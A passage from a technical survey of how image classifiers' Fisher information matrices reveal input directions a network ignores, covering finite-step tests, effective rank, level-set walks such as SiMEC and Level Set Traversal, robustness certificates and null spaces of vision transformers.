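Here F_S and F_T are the Fisher matrices after rescaling the probabilities within each set to add up to 1, and m_S and m_T are the average logit gradients in each set. Truncating and rescaling replaces F by F_S, which misses any movement of probability between the two sets. If q = 0.99 and the average slopes along v differ by 5, the missing term contributes about 0.25 to vᵀFv. Treating all the dropped tokens as a single outcome called "other" restores this term and loses only (1 − q)F_T. Since F_T has no negative eigenvalues, this pooling can make a direction look more invariant than it is, but never less.

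### Testing a direction at finite step lengths

All these methods describe infinitesimal steps. A direct test takes real steps along v and needs no gradients:

1. Choose step lengths t on the scale that matters for the application, with both signs. For a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 is a step of length 1.74.
2. Run the network on x + t·v for each t and compute KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + t·v)).
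3. Repeat with perhaps 100 random unit vectors and with the top eigenvector of F.
4. Plot KL divergence against |t|, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

On log-log axes, t² growth along a sensitive direction has a slope of 2, and t⁴ growth along a null direction of a smooth network has a slope of 4. Testing both signs of t matters because a ReLU network may have a kink on only one side of the input.

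With ten classes, F has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so for a random direction v in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, vᵀFv averages at most 1/341 of the top eigenvalue. A direction can therefore look flat beside the top eigenvector and still be no flatter than a random one. To claim that a network has become specially invariant along a particular direction, one should show that the curve for that direction stays below most of the random curves.

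Invariance to finite steps along each of several directions also does not guarantee invariance along their linear combinations, although any linear combination of null directions of F is itself null. For example, a logit difference of x₁x₂ stays at zero for steps of any length from the origin along either axis, but a step of length t along the diagonal changes it by t²/2. Testing a whole subspace therefore requires random combinations of the basis vectors as well as the basis vectors.

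### A study of medical images

Sengupta and Anastasio used the Gram method to study which parts of a medical image a classifier responds to. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 on three tasks, repeating each experiment with ten random initialisations.

| Task | Image size | Training images | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans: normal, drusen (deposits under the retina) or abnormal blood vessel growth | 256 × 256 | 6,000 | 0.98 |
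| Chest X-rays: enlarged heart or not | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,600 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Simulated brain MRI: faint added signal or not | 256 × 256 | 8,904 | 0.96–0.97 |

For each image, they kept the leading eigenvectors of F whose eigenvalues together made up a chosen share of the total, and projected the image onto them. They call the projection the task-sensitive map and the rest of the image the task-insensitive map. They then replaced 1, 2 or 3 percent of the pixels with Gaussian noise, choosing those with the largest magnitudes in the task-sensitive map in one version and those with the smallest magnitudes in the task-insensitive map in the other.

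The outcome measure was the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) after noise on task-insensitive pixels, divided by the F1 score after noise on task-sensitive pixels. A high ratio means that the method separated harmful noise from harmless noise. The comparison included six attribution methods, which score pixels by their supposed importance to the prediction: DeepSHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. The Fisher maps had the highest ratio for every classifier and task.

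This result is weaker evidence for the Fisher method than it seems. Two of the three tasks have only two classes, so F has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, u = ∇s/‖∇s‖, where s is the logit difference. The task-sensitive map is then (uᵀx)u, a scalar multiple of the input gradient. Scaling does not change the ranking of the pixels, so the method selects the same pixels as a plain gradient map, which was not among the six methods compared. On these two tasks, the comparison cannot show that the Fisher matrix adds anything to the gradient when choosing sensitive pixels.

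Another problem is that the Fisher method's higher ratio could come partly from its different rule for choosing insensitive pixels. It picks the smallest entries of the task-insensitive map. In an image with tens of thousands of pixels, removing the component along one direction usually changes little, so this map is nearly the original image. Its smallest entries are pixels with values close to zero, which may be black background, depending on how the values were scaled. For the six attribution methods, Sengupta and Anastasio took both the highest and the lowest pixels from the same map.

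The experiment also changes pixels rather than moving along eigenvectors. If noise changes the chosen pixels independently, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected KL divergence for two classes is about ½p₁p₂σ² times the sum of the squared gradient entries at those pixels. For weak noise, choosing the pixels with the largest squared entries must therefore produce the largest expected divergence. Replacing a pixel is a large change, so the study gives some evidence that gradients at x remain useful for ranking pixels well beyond infinitesimal steps. But it does not show how the predictive distribution behaves along the eigenvectors, and F1 changes only when a predicted label changes. A line test along u and along random null directions would address both gaps.

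On the chest X-rays, VGG16's sensitive component was more concentrated near the borders of the heart and ResNet18's was more spread out, although the two networks performed about equally well. Sengupta and Anastasio interpret this as a difference in the networks' local behaviour. They do not claim that either network uses better clinical evidence or that the maps outline relevant anatomy.

### Effective rank

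The rank of F counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, however small. Effective rank instead estimates how many directions carry most of the sensitivity. Let qᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ be the share of eigenvalue i. Three definitions are common:

- The entropy version is exp(−Σqᵢ ln qᵢ).
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals 1/Σqᵢ².
- The threshold version is the smallest number K of leading eigenvalues whose shares add up to at least ρ. Sengupta and Anastasio use it to decide how many eigenvectors to keep.

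If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy version and the participation ratio both give n. Otherwise the definitions disagree. For example, a matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but the entropy version gives about 3.0 and the participation ratio about 2.4. Some authors use the singular values of the Jacobian J instead of eigenvalues. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, and taking roots makes the spectrum more even.

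| Definition | From 6, 2, 1, 1 | From their square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.97 | 3.71 |
| Participation ratio | 2.38 | 3.44 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.85 | 3 | 4 |

The effective rank of the same matrix ranges from 2.38 to 4, depending on the definition. In the last row, raising ρ to 0.95 changes the effective rank from 3 to 4, and lowering ρ to 0.7 changes it to 2. None of the definitions measures the size of the response, since multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves every effective rank unchanged.

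Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, applied the participation ratio to the singular values of the Jacobians of 26 pretrained vision encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector that other programs can use, so these Jacobians measure changes in the embedding rather than in a predictive distribution. They probed each encoder's Jacobian with 32 random perpendicular directions at each of 100 images, so the effective rank could not exceed 32. The averages ranged from 14.1 to 29.9.

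They compared these values with a test of whether an encoder represents which shape is where. The query image might contain a circle on the left and a square on the right. The encoder's choice is whichever of four candidates in other colours has the embedding most similar to the query's, and it is correct if that candidate has the same arrangement. Effective rank correlated with accuracy at r = 0.69, whereas three measures of how evenly embeddings spread out correlated at between 0.02 and 0.11. Across 13 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, effective rank also correlated at 0.69 with accuracy on a test using natural images.

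The correlation across the 26 encoders depends heavily on the three built on ResNet-50, which have both the highest effective ranks and the highest accuracies. Without them, r falls to about 0.46. Also, 21 of the 26 encoders scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so most of the comparison is between encoders that fail the test.

In a control experiment that bears more directly on local invariance, Chung and Kim computed each encoder's effective rank on images of random noise before and after training. The average fell from 30.9 with random weights, close to the maximum of 32, to 18.4 after training, and the rank fell for every encoder. Training had concentrated the encoders' responses in fewer of the probed directions.

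### The effect of units and norms

The exact null space doesn't depend on the units of the inputs, but the ranking of the other directions does. Suppose a network has three inputs and F is diagonal with entries 1, 0.01 and 0. The second input looks nearly irrelevant. If we express it in metres instead of centimetres, a change of one unit has 100 times the effect on the logits, so its entry in F rises by a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to 100, while the third entry stays at 0. The second direction is now the most sensitive, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

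If x = Az for an invertible matrix A, the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is AᵀFA. This matrix maps a vector v to zero exactly when F maps Av to zero, so its null space represents the same changes to the input, but its nonzero eigenvalues are generally different. Dividing all pixel values of an image by 255 multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The choice of units matters more when the inputs are of different kinds, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, because changing the units of one input can change the eigenvalues' relative sizes.

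The choice of norm has a similar effect. Suppose a logit difference has slope 1 at one pixel and slope 0.01 at each of 10,000 others. A step of Euclidean length 1 changes the logit difference by 1, whether the step is confined to the single pixel or spread evenly over the others. If instead each pixel may change by at most 1, changing the single pixel still changes the logit difference by at most 1, but changing all the others can change it by 100. "Nearly invariant" therefore has meaning only after specifying which input changes count as equally large.

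Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that removes this dependence. It takes a quantity f of interest, usually −ln p_y for a label y, and compares its change with the change in the whole predictive distribution:

FI = max over v of (∇fᵀv)²/(vᵀFv)

where v ranges over the directions that are not null. A change of units alters the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Shu and Zhu prove this for every smooth, invertible change of coordinates and compute the maximum as ∇fᵀF⁺∇f, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The method also applies to changes in a network's weights, where it allows comparisons between layers with very different scales.

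But removing the units also removes the information about distance. If all the pixels can vary and F has its full rank of C − 1, the formula with f = −ln p_y reduces to

FI = (1 − p_y)/p_y

Let aₖ be the slope of logit k along v. The numerator is (a_y − Σpₖaₖ)², and the denominator is the variance of the slopes, weighted by p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their ratio is at most (1 − p_y)/p_y, and it reaches this value when v raises only the logit of y. This maximum does not depend on the slopes, so the measure depends only on the network's confidence.

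Shu and Zhu trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and found that 90 percent of training images had values below 0.023 for the predicted label, while 90 percent of test images had values below 0.343. If F has full rank, as Tron and Fioresi found on average for their MNIST classifiers, these thresholds are equivalent to confidences of 97.8 and 74.5 percent. Judged by precision and recall, the measure was also better than the gradient norm at detecting artificial images made by overlapping two handwritten digits. A low probability for the assigned label is a sensible way to detect such images, but it is not evidence about which directions are invariant.

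Shu and Zhu also compute the measure for single pixels, where it depends on how a pixel affects the classes relative to one another, but still not on how strongly it affects them. With only two classes, every greyscale pixel with a nonzero slope gets the same value. The single-pixel maps were more useful in their ten-class experiments, where changing the highest-scoring pixel altered the predictions for two example images. Measuring how far an input can move before the prediction changes still requires choosing a unit of distance, perhaps based on the variation in real data or on what people can see.

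### Overlap between subspaces

Once we have the sensitive directions at two inputs, we need a number for how similar they are. Individual eigenvectors are a poor basis for comparison, since those with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate among themselves after a tiny change. It is better to compare the subspaces they span. Let the columns of U and V be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the sensitive subspaces at x and x′. Their overlap is

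o = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)²

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional input space is the share of a vector's squared length that lies in the second subspace, averaged over vectors in the first. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If one subspace is random, the average overlap is k/d, which is the chance level. For the logit difference x₁x₂, the sensitive direction is (1, 1)/√2 at the point (1, 1) and (1, 2)/√5 at (2, 1), and their overlap is 0.9. At (1, 0) the sensitive direction is (0, 1), and its overlap with the direction at (1, 1) is 0.5, the chance level for k = 1 and d = 2.

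For a CIFAR-10 classifier with k = 9, the chance level is 9/3,072, or 0.003. Applying the same measure to the null spaces gives a very different impression. Each has d − k dimensions, and their overlap is

(d − 2k + k·o)/(d − k)

Even if the two sensitive subspaces are perpendicular, so that o = 0, the overlap between the null spaces is 0.997, because each null space fills nearly the whole input space. An overlap of 99.7 percent is therefore no evidence that the network's output is insensitive to the same directions at both inputs, and comparisons should use the sensitive subspaces.

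An overlap above k/d may reflect only a general pattern that gradients at different images share, such as being weak near the image borders. Comparing these gradients with those of an untrained network of the same architecture can show how much of the overlap comes from the architecture alone.

Sengupta and Anastasio made a related comparison between the task-sensitive maps of an image and an adversarial version of it. For retinal scans and chest X-rays, the average correlation between the two maps was close to zero, lower than for any of the attribution methods. This suggests the sensitive directions can change a lot over a short distance. However, positive and negative correlations can cancel in an average. Overlap is the safer measure because o uses squared inner products, which are never negative.

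### Comparing models at the same image

Overlap can also compare two networks at one image, but it ignores the sizes of the eigenvalues. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, proposed an alternative that looks for the changes to an image on which a set of models disagree most. For two distortions v₁ and v₂ of equal length, each model m receives the score

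rₘ = ln(v₁ᵀFₘv₁ / v₂ᵀFₘv₂)

The score is positive if the model is more sensitive to v₁ than to v₂. The principal distortions are the pair v₁ and v₂ for which the scores vary most across the models. Multiplying a model's Fisher matrix by a constant doesn't change its score, so a model doesn't get an extreme score merely because all its responses are large.

With two models A and B, v₁ maximises the ratio of A's sensitivity to B's and v₂ minimises it. If A has the Fisher matrix [4 0; 0 1] and B has [1 0; 0 4], the principal distortions are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with scores of 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, so comparing effective ranks would not distinguish the models. If people notice v₁ at a lower strength than v₂, their vision agrees better with A than with B at this image.

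The Fisher matrices in this work describe a model's internal representation under assumed random noise, and they usually have far fewer null directions than the Fisher matrix of the probabilities over C classes. When one applies the method to F(x) for a classifier, a null direction makes the numerator or denominator zero and the score infinite or undefined. One can avoid this by restricting the search to directions to which every model is sensitive, or by adding a small constant to each sensitivity. The constant then determines how strongly directions to which only one of the models is insensitive affect the comparison.

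## How far a local invariance extends

The Fisher matrix at x describes infinitesimal steps, so it doesn't determine how far an input can move along a null direction before the prediction changes. In the two-class example with logit difference s = x₁x₂, a straight step of length t from (1, 1) along the null direction gives s = 1 − t²/2, which hardly changes for small t. At t = √2 the input reaches (2, 0), where s = 0 and both classes have probability 0.5. Beyond that point the predicted label changes, and the probability of class 1 falls from 73 percent at t = 0 to 27 percent at t = 2.

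The level set x₁x₂ = 1 passes through the same starting point. Moving along this curve, through (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and beyond, never changes the probabilities, but the direction of movement has to keep changing. At (2, 0.5) the null direction is (4, −1)/√17, which is 31 degrees away from the null direction at the start. A long straight step can therefore change the probabilities even if its direction is tangent to the level set at the starting point.

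The length of a safe straight step depends on the tolerance ε. For a smooth network, the KL divergence along a null direction is about (t⁴/8)Var(hₖ), where hₖ is the curvature of logit k, so it stays below ε up to about

t = (8ε/Var(hₖ))^(1/4)

With a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the example allows a step of 0.45 along the null direction and 0.07 along the sensitive one. A tolerance 10,000 times stricter makes the null step 10 times shorter and the sensitive step 100 times shorter. The stricter the tolerance, the longer the null step is relative to the sensitive one.

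### Exact invariance inside a linear region

In a ReLU network, a null direction of F is exact up to the border of the linear region around x, and we can calculate the distance to that border. Let zᵢ(x) be the number that enters ReLU unit i. Within the region it is linear in x, like the logits, so along v it reaches zero at

tᵢ = −zᵢ(x) / (∇zᵢ(x)·v)

The distance to the border is the smallest positive tᵢ over all the units. If one unit has zᵢ = 0.3 and zᵢ falls by 2 for each step of length 1 along v, the border is at most 0.15 away. A large network has many units, and the nearest kink determines the distance, so exact invariance may end after a very short step, even where the prediction hardly changes beyond the kink.

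*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that neighbouring regions share enough null directions to explain long straight paths of nearly constant confidence. For a single output, each region has one gradient, which excludes one dimension. The n regions along a path therefore typically share d − n null dimensions, which is still a very large number for images.

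However, a direction that is null in two neighbouring regions does not lead from one into the other unless the logit difference s has the same gradient in both. Let s have gradient w₁ on one side of a flat border and w₂ on the other. Because s is continuous, both linear formulas agree everywhere on the border, so w₁ − w₂ must be perpendicular to it. If v is null on both sides, then (w₁ − w₂)·v = 0, so v runs parallel to the border unless the two gradients are equal. For example, if s = max(0, x₁), every direction is null where x₁ < 0, but only (0, 1) and its opposite are null where x₁ > 0, and both run parallel to the border at x₁ = 0. A straight line that enters a region with a different gradient therefore cannot keep s exactly constant on both sides, and long straight paths through many such regions can be invariant only approximately.

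### Following a level set along a null curve

Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, follow a level set by recomputing the null direction after every step. They choose a measure of distance between outputs, usually Euclidean, and use the Jacobian of the outputs to carry it back to the input space. The length of a small input step is then the size of the output change it causes. This measure is degenerate because a step along a null direction has length zero. A null curve follows a null direction at every point, so its length is also zero. For a softmax classifier, these null directions are the same as those of F, although the nonzero eigenvalues generally differ.

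The output is constant along a null curve, but two points with the same output need not lie on the same null curve. In the example, (−1, −1) also gives s = 1, but it lies on the other branch of the hyperbola, and s changes along every path between the two branches.

For networks with a single null dimension, Benfenati and Marta propose an algorithm called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class):

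1. Compute the degenerate metric at the current point and find its eigenvectors.
2. Take the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.
3. Reverse its sign if it points against the previous step. Numerical software may return either sign, and without this check the walk could turn back.
4. Move a distance δ along it, and repeat.

Each step is still a short straight line, so errors accumulate. In the example, one step of length δ multiplies s by 1 − δ²/(x₁² + x₂²). Over a total length of √2, a single step reduces s from 1 to 0, ten steps reduce it to 0.93, and a hundred reduce it to 0.993.

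Correcting after each step can remove most of the error. After the single long step to (2, 0), the gradient of s is (0, 2). A move along this gradient, sized to raise s from 0 to 1, leads to (2, 0.5), which lies exactly on the level set. For a curved function, one correction usually leaves a smaller error, and the correction can be repeated.

Pixel values must also stay within their permitted range. Benfenati and Marta point out that moving an out-of-range point back can take it off the level set, so one may have to stop at the edge of the range instead. Their theory assumes smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU.

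*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to transformers. The walk moves through the space of embeddings, the vectors into which a transformer converts image patches or pieces of text. The null space now has many dimensions, so SiMEC picks one null eigenvector at random at each step. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, picks eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues to change the output.

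SiMEC's default step is 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the metric. This can be much too long. At (1, 1) in the example, with Euclidean distance between the probabilities, λ is 0.155 and the step is 2.54. A single null step of that length lowers the probability of class 1 from 73 to 10 percent. λ measures how fast the output changes along the sensitive direction, but the error of a null step depends on how fast the null direction turns. The random choice of eigenvectors also makes exploration slow. If successive directions are roughly perpendicular, 1,000 steps end only about 32 step lengths from the start.

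The experiments are preliminary. Benfenati and colleagues trained a four-layer vision transformer on MNIST and show one SiMEC walk and one SiMExp walk from an image of an 8. After 1,000 steps, the prediction was still 8 with SiMEC but was 4 with SiMExp. They also applied both methods to eight sentences, using a version of the language model BERT trained to detect hate speech. Some sentences produced by SiMEC received a different label, but the probability of the original label stayed approximately constant and higher than with SiMExp. These tests cannot show how accurately SiMEC follows a level set in BERT. To obtain readable sentences, the method limits the embeddings to a plausible range and replaces them with actual words, and either step can change the prediction.

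### Leaves and the walks between them

Grementieri and Fioresi divide the input space in the opposite way. Their leaves are surfaces tangent to the sensitive directions, which are spanned by the gradients of ln pₖ. The prediction changes along a leaf and stays the same, to leading order, at right angles to it. In the example, the leaves are the curves on which x₁² − x₂² is constant, and they cross the level sets at right angles. The leaf through (1, 1) is the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

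| Walk | Directions followed | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SiMEC | Null | Unchanged, apart from step errors |
| SiMExp | Sensitive | Changes |
| Along a leaf | Sensitive | Changes |
| Across leaves | Null | Unchanged, apart from step errors |

Grementieri and Fioresi tested both kinds of leaf walk on a small convolutional network for MNIST. To move across leaves, they fixed a random direction and projected it onto the null space of F at every new point. The digits gradually turned into unreadable noise, while the network kept assigning a high probability to the original digit. This is evidence that an invariance can extend a long way if the walk keeps adjusting its direction. But they report confidence in the class rather than the KL divergence along the walk. They also used a partly trained network, saved after ten passes through the training data, because the eigenvalues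 of F shrink later in training.

At each step along a leaf, they took the difference between the current image and a target image, kept only its sensitive part, and moved a distance of 0.1 in that direction. In their examples, these walks connected pairs of clean test images, some within 5,000 steps. A walk from a noisy image toward a clean target did not reach it in 10,000 steps and ended at a noisy version of the target. They concluded that clean images share one leaf and that other leaves contain noise, but the walks support this only for the pairs they tried.

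Level sets exist wherever a smooth network's F has constant rank, but leaves may not exist there. A short walk along one sensitive direction, then a second, then back along the first and back along the second usually ends slightly away from its start, because the sensitive directions change from point to point. Leaves exist only if this displacement is always a combination of sensitive directions.

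Tron and Fioresi checked the condition for networks trained on MNIST, which have nine sensitive directions at a typical point. With ReLU units, the displacements added no dimensions to these nine. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they expanded the space to 44.84 dimensions on average, and with sigmoid units to 45. Nine directions and their 36 pairs can span at most 45 dimensions, so the GeLU and sigmoid networks failed the condition by nearly the largest possible margin.

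ReLU networks meet the condition because the gradients of the logit differences are constant inside a linear region. Both the leaves and the level sets are therefore flat there and bend only at kinks. The theorem of Grementieri and Fioresi required F to have the same rank everywhere. The 2024 extension by Tron and Fioresi allows the rank to vary, so a leaf may have fewer dimensions in one region than in the next. They prove that the rank changes only at kinks. Where the rank is 1, every small change to the input moves the prediction along the same one-dimensional path.

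### Level Set Traversal

The walks described so far have no target, so they give little idea of which images a level set contains. Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that starts at a source image of one class and moves toward a target image of another while keeping the network's confidence in the source class high. Its inputs are the two images, the source label y, a scale factor η, a correction size ε, a permitted loss of confidence δ, and a maximum number of iterations m.

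1. Set the current image x to the source image and the correction u to zero.
2. Compute the difference Δ between the target image and x.
3. Compute g, the gradient at x of the loss −ln p_y.
4. Compute the coefficient c = (g·Δ)/‖g‖², so that c·g is the part of Δ along the gradient.
5. Remove that part and shorten the rest, which gives the step η(Δ − c·g). To first order, this step leaves p_y unchanged.
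6. Subtract ε·g from the correction u, and limit every entry of u to the range from −ε to ε. Adding u raises p_y slightly and makes up for losses caused by curvature.
7. Form the new image by adding the step and the correction to x.
8. If p_y at the new image is more than δ below its value at the source, stop and return x.
9. Otherwise make the new image the current one and return to line 2, for at most m iterations.

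For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.2 and m = 400. They also smoothed the correction over successive iterations.

Line 5 removes only one of 150,528 dimensions, so the step normally still points almost straight at the target and closes about 1 percent of the remaining gap. In tests on 500 images with a normally trained ResNet-50, the root-mean-square pixel difference from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.141 after 100 iterations to 0.052 after 200. That ratio of 0.37 matches 0.99¹⁰⁰, the value expected if each step closes 1 percent of the gap. The algorithm therefore moves nearly straight from source to target, with small corrections along the way. Without these corrections (ε = 0), the final difference was 0.093 instead of 0.008, probably because the model's confidence fell too far on many walks and they stopped early.

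After each walk, the researchers also tested the straight line from the source to the final image, and the triangle whose corners are the source and two final images for different targets. The next table shows the average confidence in the source class as the walks went further. The share of the gap closed is 1 − 0.99^m.

| Iterations | Gap closed | Pixel difference from target | Confidence on straight line | Confidence in triangle |
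|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.141 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.052 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.019 | 0.985 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.008 | 0.960 | 0.56 |

Along the chosen lines, the network's confidence stayed high almost all the way to an image of another class. In one example, it still classified an image that looks like a Scottish terrier as "goose" with high confidence. At points between these lines, confidence dropped much sooner.

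Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the main comparison on about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each. They tested ResNet-50, DeiT-S (a small vision transformer), and a robust version of each. The robust versions were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on images deliberately perturbed by up to 4/255 per pixel value.

| Model | Confidence at source | On straight lines | In triangles | Pixel difference from target |
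|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The robust ResNet-50 stayed confident over much more of the triangles than the normal one, although its confidence at the source was lower. But its final images were further from their targets, which makes high confidence easier to maintain. The comparison therefore reflects both the difference between the networks and how far the walks went.

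Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, because their Level Set Traversal method finds straight arms that reach from the source image towards images of many other classes. A set is star-shaped around a centre if the straight line from the centre to any other point of the set stays inside the set. The researchers' comparison with ordinary adversarial attacks shows that the region as a whole is not star-shaped. They took an image of one class and slightly perturbed an image from another class until ResNet-50 assigned it to the first class. The network was confident in that class at both ends of the straight line between the two images, but its median confidence over 1,000 pairs fell to nearly zero in the middle.

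### Why the straight paths do not contradict the curved example

A straight path can leave a level set and still keep the model's confidence high. In the example s = x₁x₂, a straight step along the null direction follows a tangent and leaves the level set at once. A line between two points of the level set is a chord, which also leaves the level set but stays in a region of high confidence. The points (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both have s = 1, where the probability of class 1 is 0.73. At their midpoint, (2, 2/3), s = 4/3 and the probability is 0.79. The whole chord stays in the region where the probability is at least 0.73, called a superlevel set. This region has as many dimensions as the input space, so it can contain straight paths that the thin, curved level set does not.

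The measured lines behave similarly. For the robust ResNet-50 and the normal DeiT-S, the average confidence along the lines was higher than at the source, so the paths cannot lie exactly in one level set. The chord's direction at (1, 1) is not null either, since s initially rises along it. The experiments show that high confidence can persist along a long straight line, which is a weaker property than a constant prediction.

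The straight paths also differ from the tangent step because the algorithm adapts their endpoint to the network, whereas a tangent direction has no endpoint. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence falls rapidly just beyond the final image on the same line. The success of the search does not imply that confidence would stay high over the same distance in an arbitrary direction, null or otherwise.

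The algorithm controls only p_y, so probability can move freely among the other classes. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.76, 0.239 and 0.001, and a path swaps the last two. The confidence in the first class is the same at both ends of the path, but the KL divergence between the two output distributions is 1.3. Controlling the whole distribution would require removing all the sensitive directions in line 5, up to 999 for ImageNet, and correcting all the logit differences in line 6. This would take about as many backward passes per iteration as there are classes, and it would show whether the straight arms still exist under the stricter condition.

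### What a certificate can guarantee

Finding an invariant path proves nothing about the inputs next to it. A certificate is a proof that the predicted label is the same for every input in a region. The simplest kind uses the logit margin m. If no logit difference can change by more than L per unit of distance within the region, the predicted label stays the same for any step shorter than m/L, in any direction. For the earlier classifier with 99.9 percent confidence, m is 6.9, so if L is 10, the certified radius is 0.69.

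The worst direction determines such a radius, and it may be neither the null direction nor the most sensitive one at x. In the example, the nearest tie from (1, 1) is √2 away along the null direction and √2 away along the diagonal towards the origin, but only 1 away straight down, at (1, 0). No certified radius at (1, 1) can therefore be larger than 1, even though a longer step along the null direction can be safe.

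An anisotropic certificate allows longer steps in some directions than in others. Suppose we can prove that a step δ changes no logit difference by more than ‖Aδ‖, where A is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1. With a margin of 6.9, the label then stays the same for steps of up to 0.69 along the first axis and 69 along the second. The certified region is an ellipse instead of a circle. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) and *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) develop such certificates.

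These certificates concern the label and not the distribution. In the case with a margin of 6.9, a two-class network could fall from 99.9 percent confidence to almost 50 percent inside the certified radius, a KL divergence of nearly 0.69, and still count as unchanged. A bound on the distribution follows from the exact formula for KL divergence. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities,

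KL ≤ (largest Δₖ − smallest Δₖ)²/8

where Δₖ is the change in logit k. If no logit difference changes by more than L per unit of distance, a step of length r gives a KL divergence of at most L²r²/8. For L = 10 and a tolerance of 0.001, the guaranteed radius is 0.009, about 77 times smaller than the radius for the label.

The anisotropic bound replaces Lr with ‖Aδ‖, so it can guarantee an unchanged distribution over much longer steps in directions where A is small. If Av = 0 for a direction v, and the same bound holds at every input and for every step, then v is in the global null space.

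## Directions that a network ignores at every input

A direction v belongs to the global null space of a network if

f(x + av) = f(x) for every input x and every number a

Li and Short (2024) introduce this definition in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* and show that such directions form a subspace. If v and w are two such directions, moving along v and then along w leaves the output unchanged, because neither has an effect from any starting point.

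If a network is differentiable everywhere, v is in the global null space exactly when J(x)v = 0 at every x, because a function whose slope is zero all along a line is constant on that line. The global null space is therefore the intersection of the null spaces of J(x) at all inputs. It can be larger for the predictive distribution p than for the logits f, because for p it also includes any directions that raise all logits equally, as in the linear classifier with four inputs.

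### The kernel of the first layer

Most networks begin by multiplying the input by a weight matrix W₁ and adding a constant vector b₁. If g stands for everything that follows, then

f(x) = g(W₁x + b₁)

The null space (or kernel) of W₁ is always contained in the global null space. If W₁v = 0, then W₁(x + av) = W₁x, so g receives the same input at x + av as at x, for every x and a. The global null space can be larger, for instance if all the outgoing weights of some first-layer unit are zero, but Li and Short expect the two to coincide in most cases.

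Some vision transformers ignore certain directions at every input. A vision transformer cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches and multiplies each patch by the same matrix to get an embedding. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 numbers. If the embedding has 768, the matrix has rank at most 768, so by the rank-nullity theorem its kernel has at least 2,304 dimensions. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 numbers, so with an embedding of the same length, the theorem does not guarantee a nonzero kernel.

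Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the kernels of pretrained models:

| Model | Patch | Numbers per patch | Embedding length | Guaranteed kernel | Measured kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
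| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

The kernel dimension of 2 for ViT-base probably comes from limited numerical precision. A square matrix with random entries has a kernel of dimension zero with probability one, but a program counts any sufficiently small singular value as zero. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a dimension of 13 for a ViT-base model and 1 for DeiT-base.

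ViT-base with 32-by-32 patches splits a 224-by-224 image into 49 patches, each of which can change along at least 2,304 kernel directions of its own. The network therefore has at least 49 × 2,304 = 112,896 globally null dimensions, 75 percent of the input space. With 16-by-16 patches, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The local null space has at least 149,529 dimensions for both patch sizes.

Convolutional networks usually have far fewer null dimensions, or none, because their filters cover overlapping windows. Li and Short consider a 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 greyscale image. Without padding at the edges, the filter turns 784 numbers into 26 × 26 = 676, which leaves 108 null dimensions. Six such filters produce 4,056 numbers, and a change to the image must be null for all six to leave the layer's output unchanged. Li and Short consider it unlikely that any nonzero change meets this condition.

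### Hiding one image inside another

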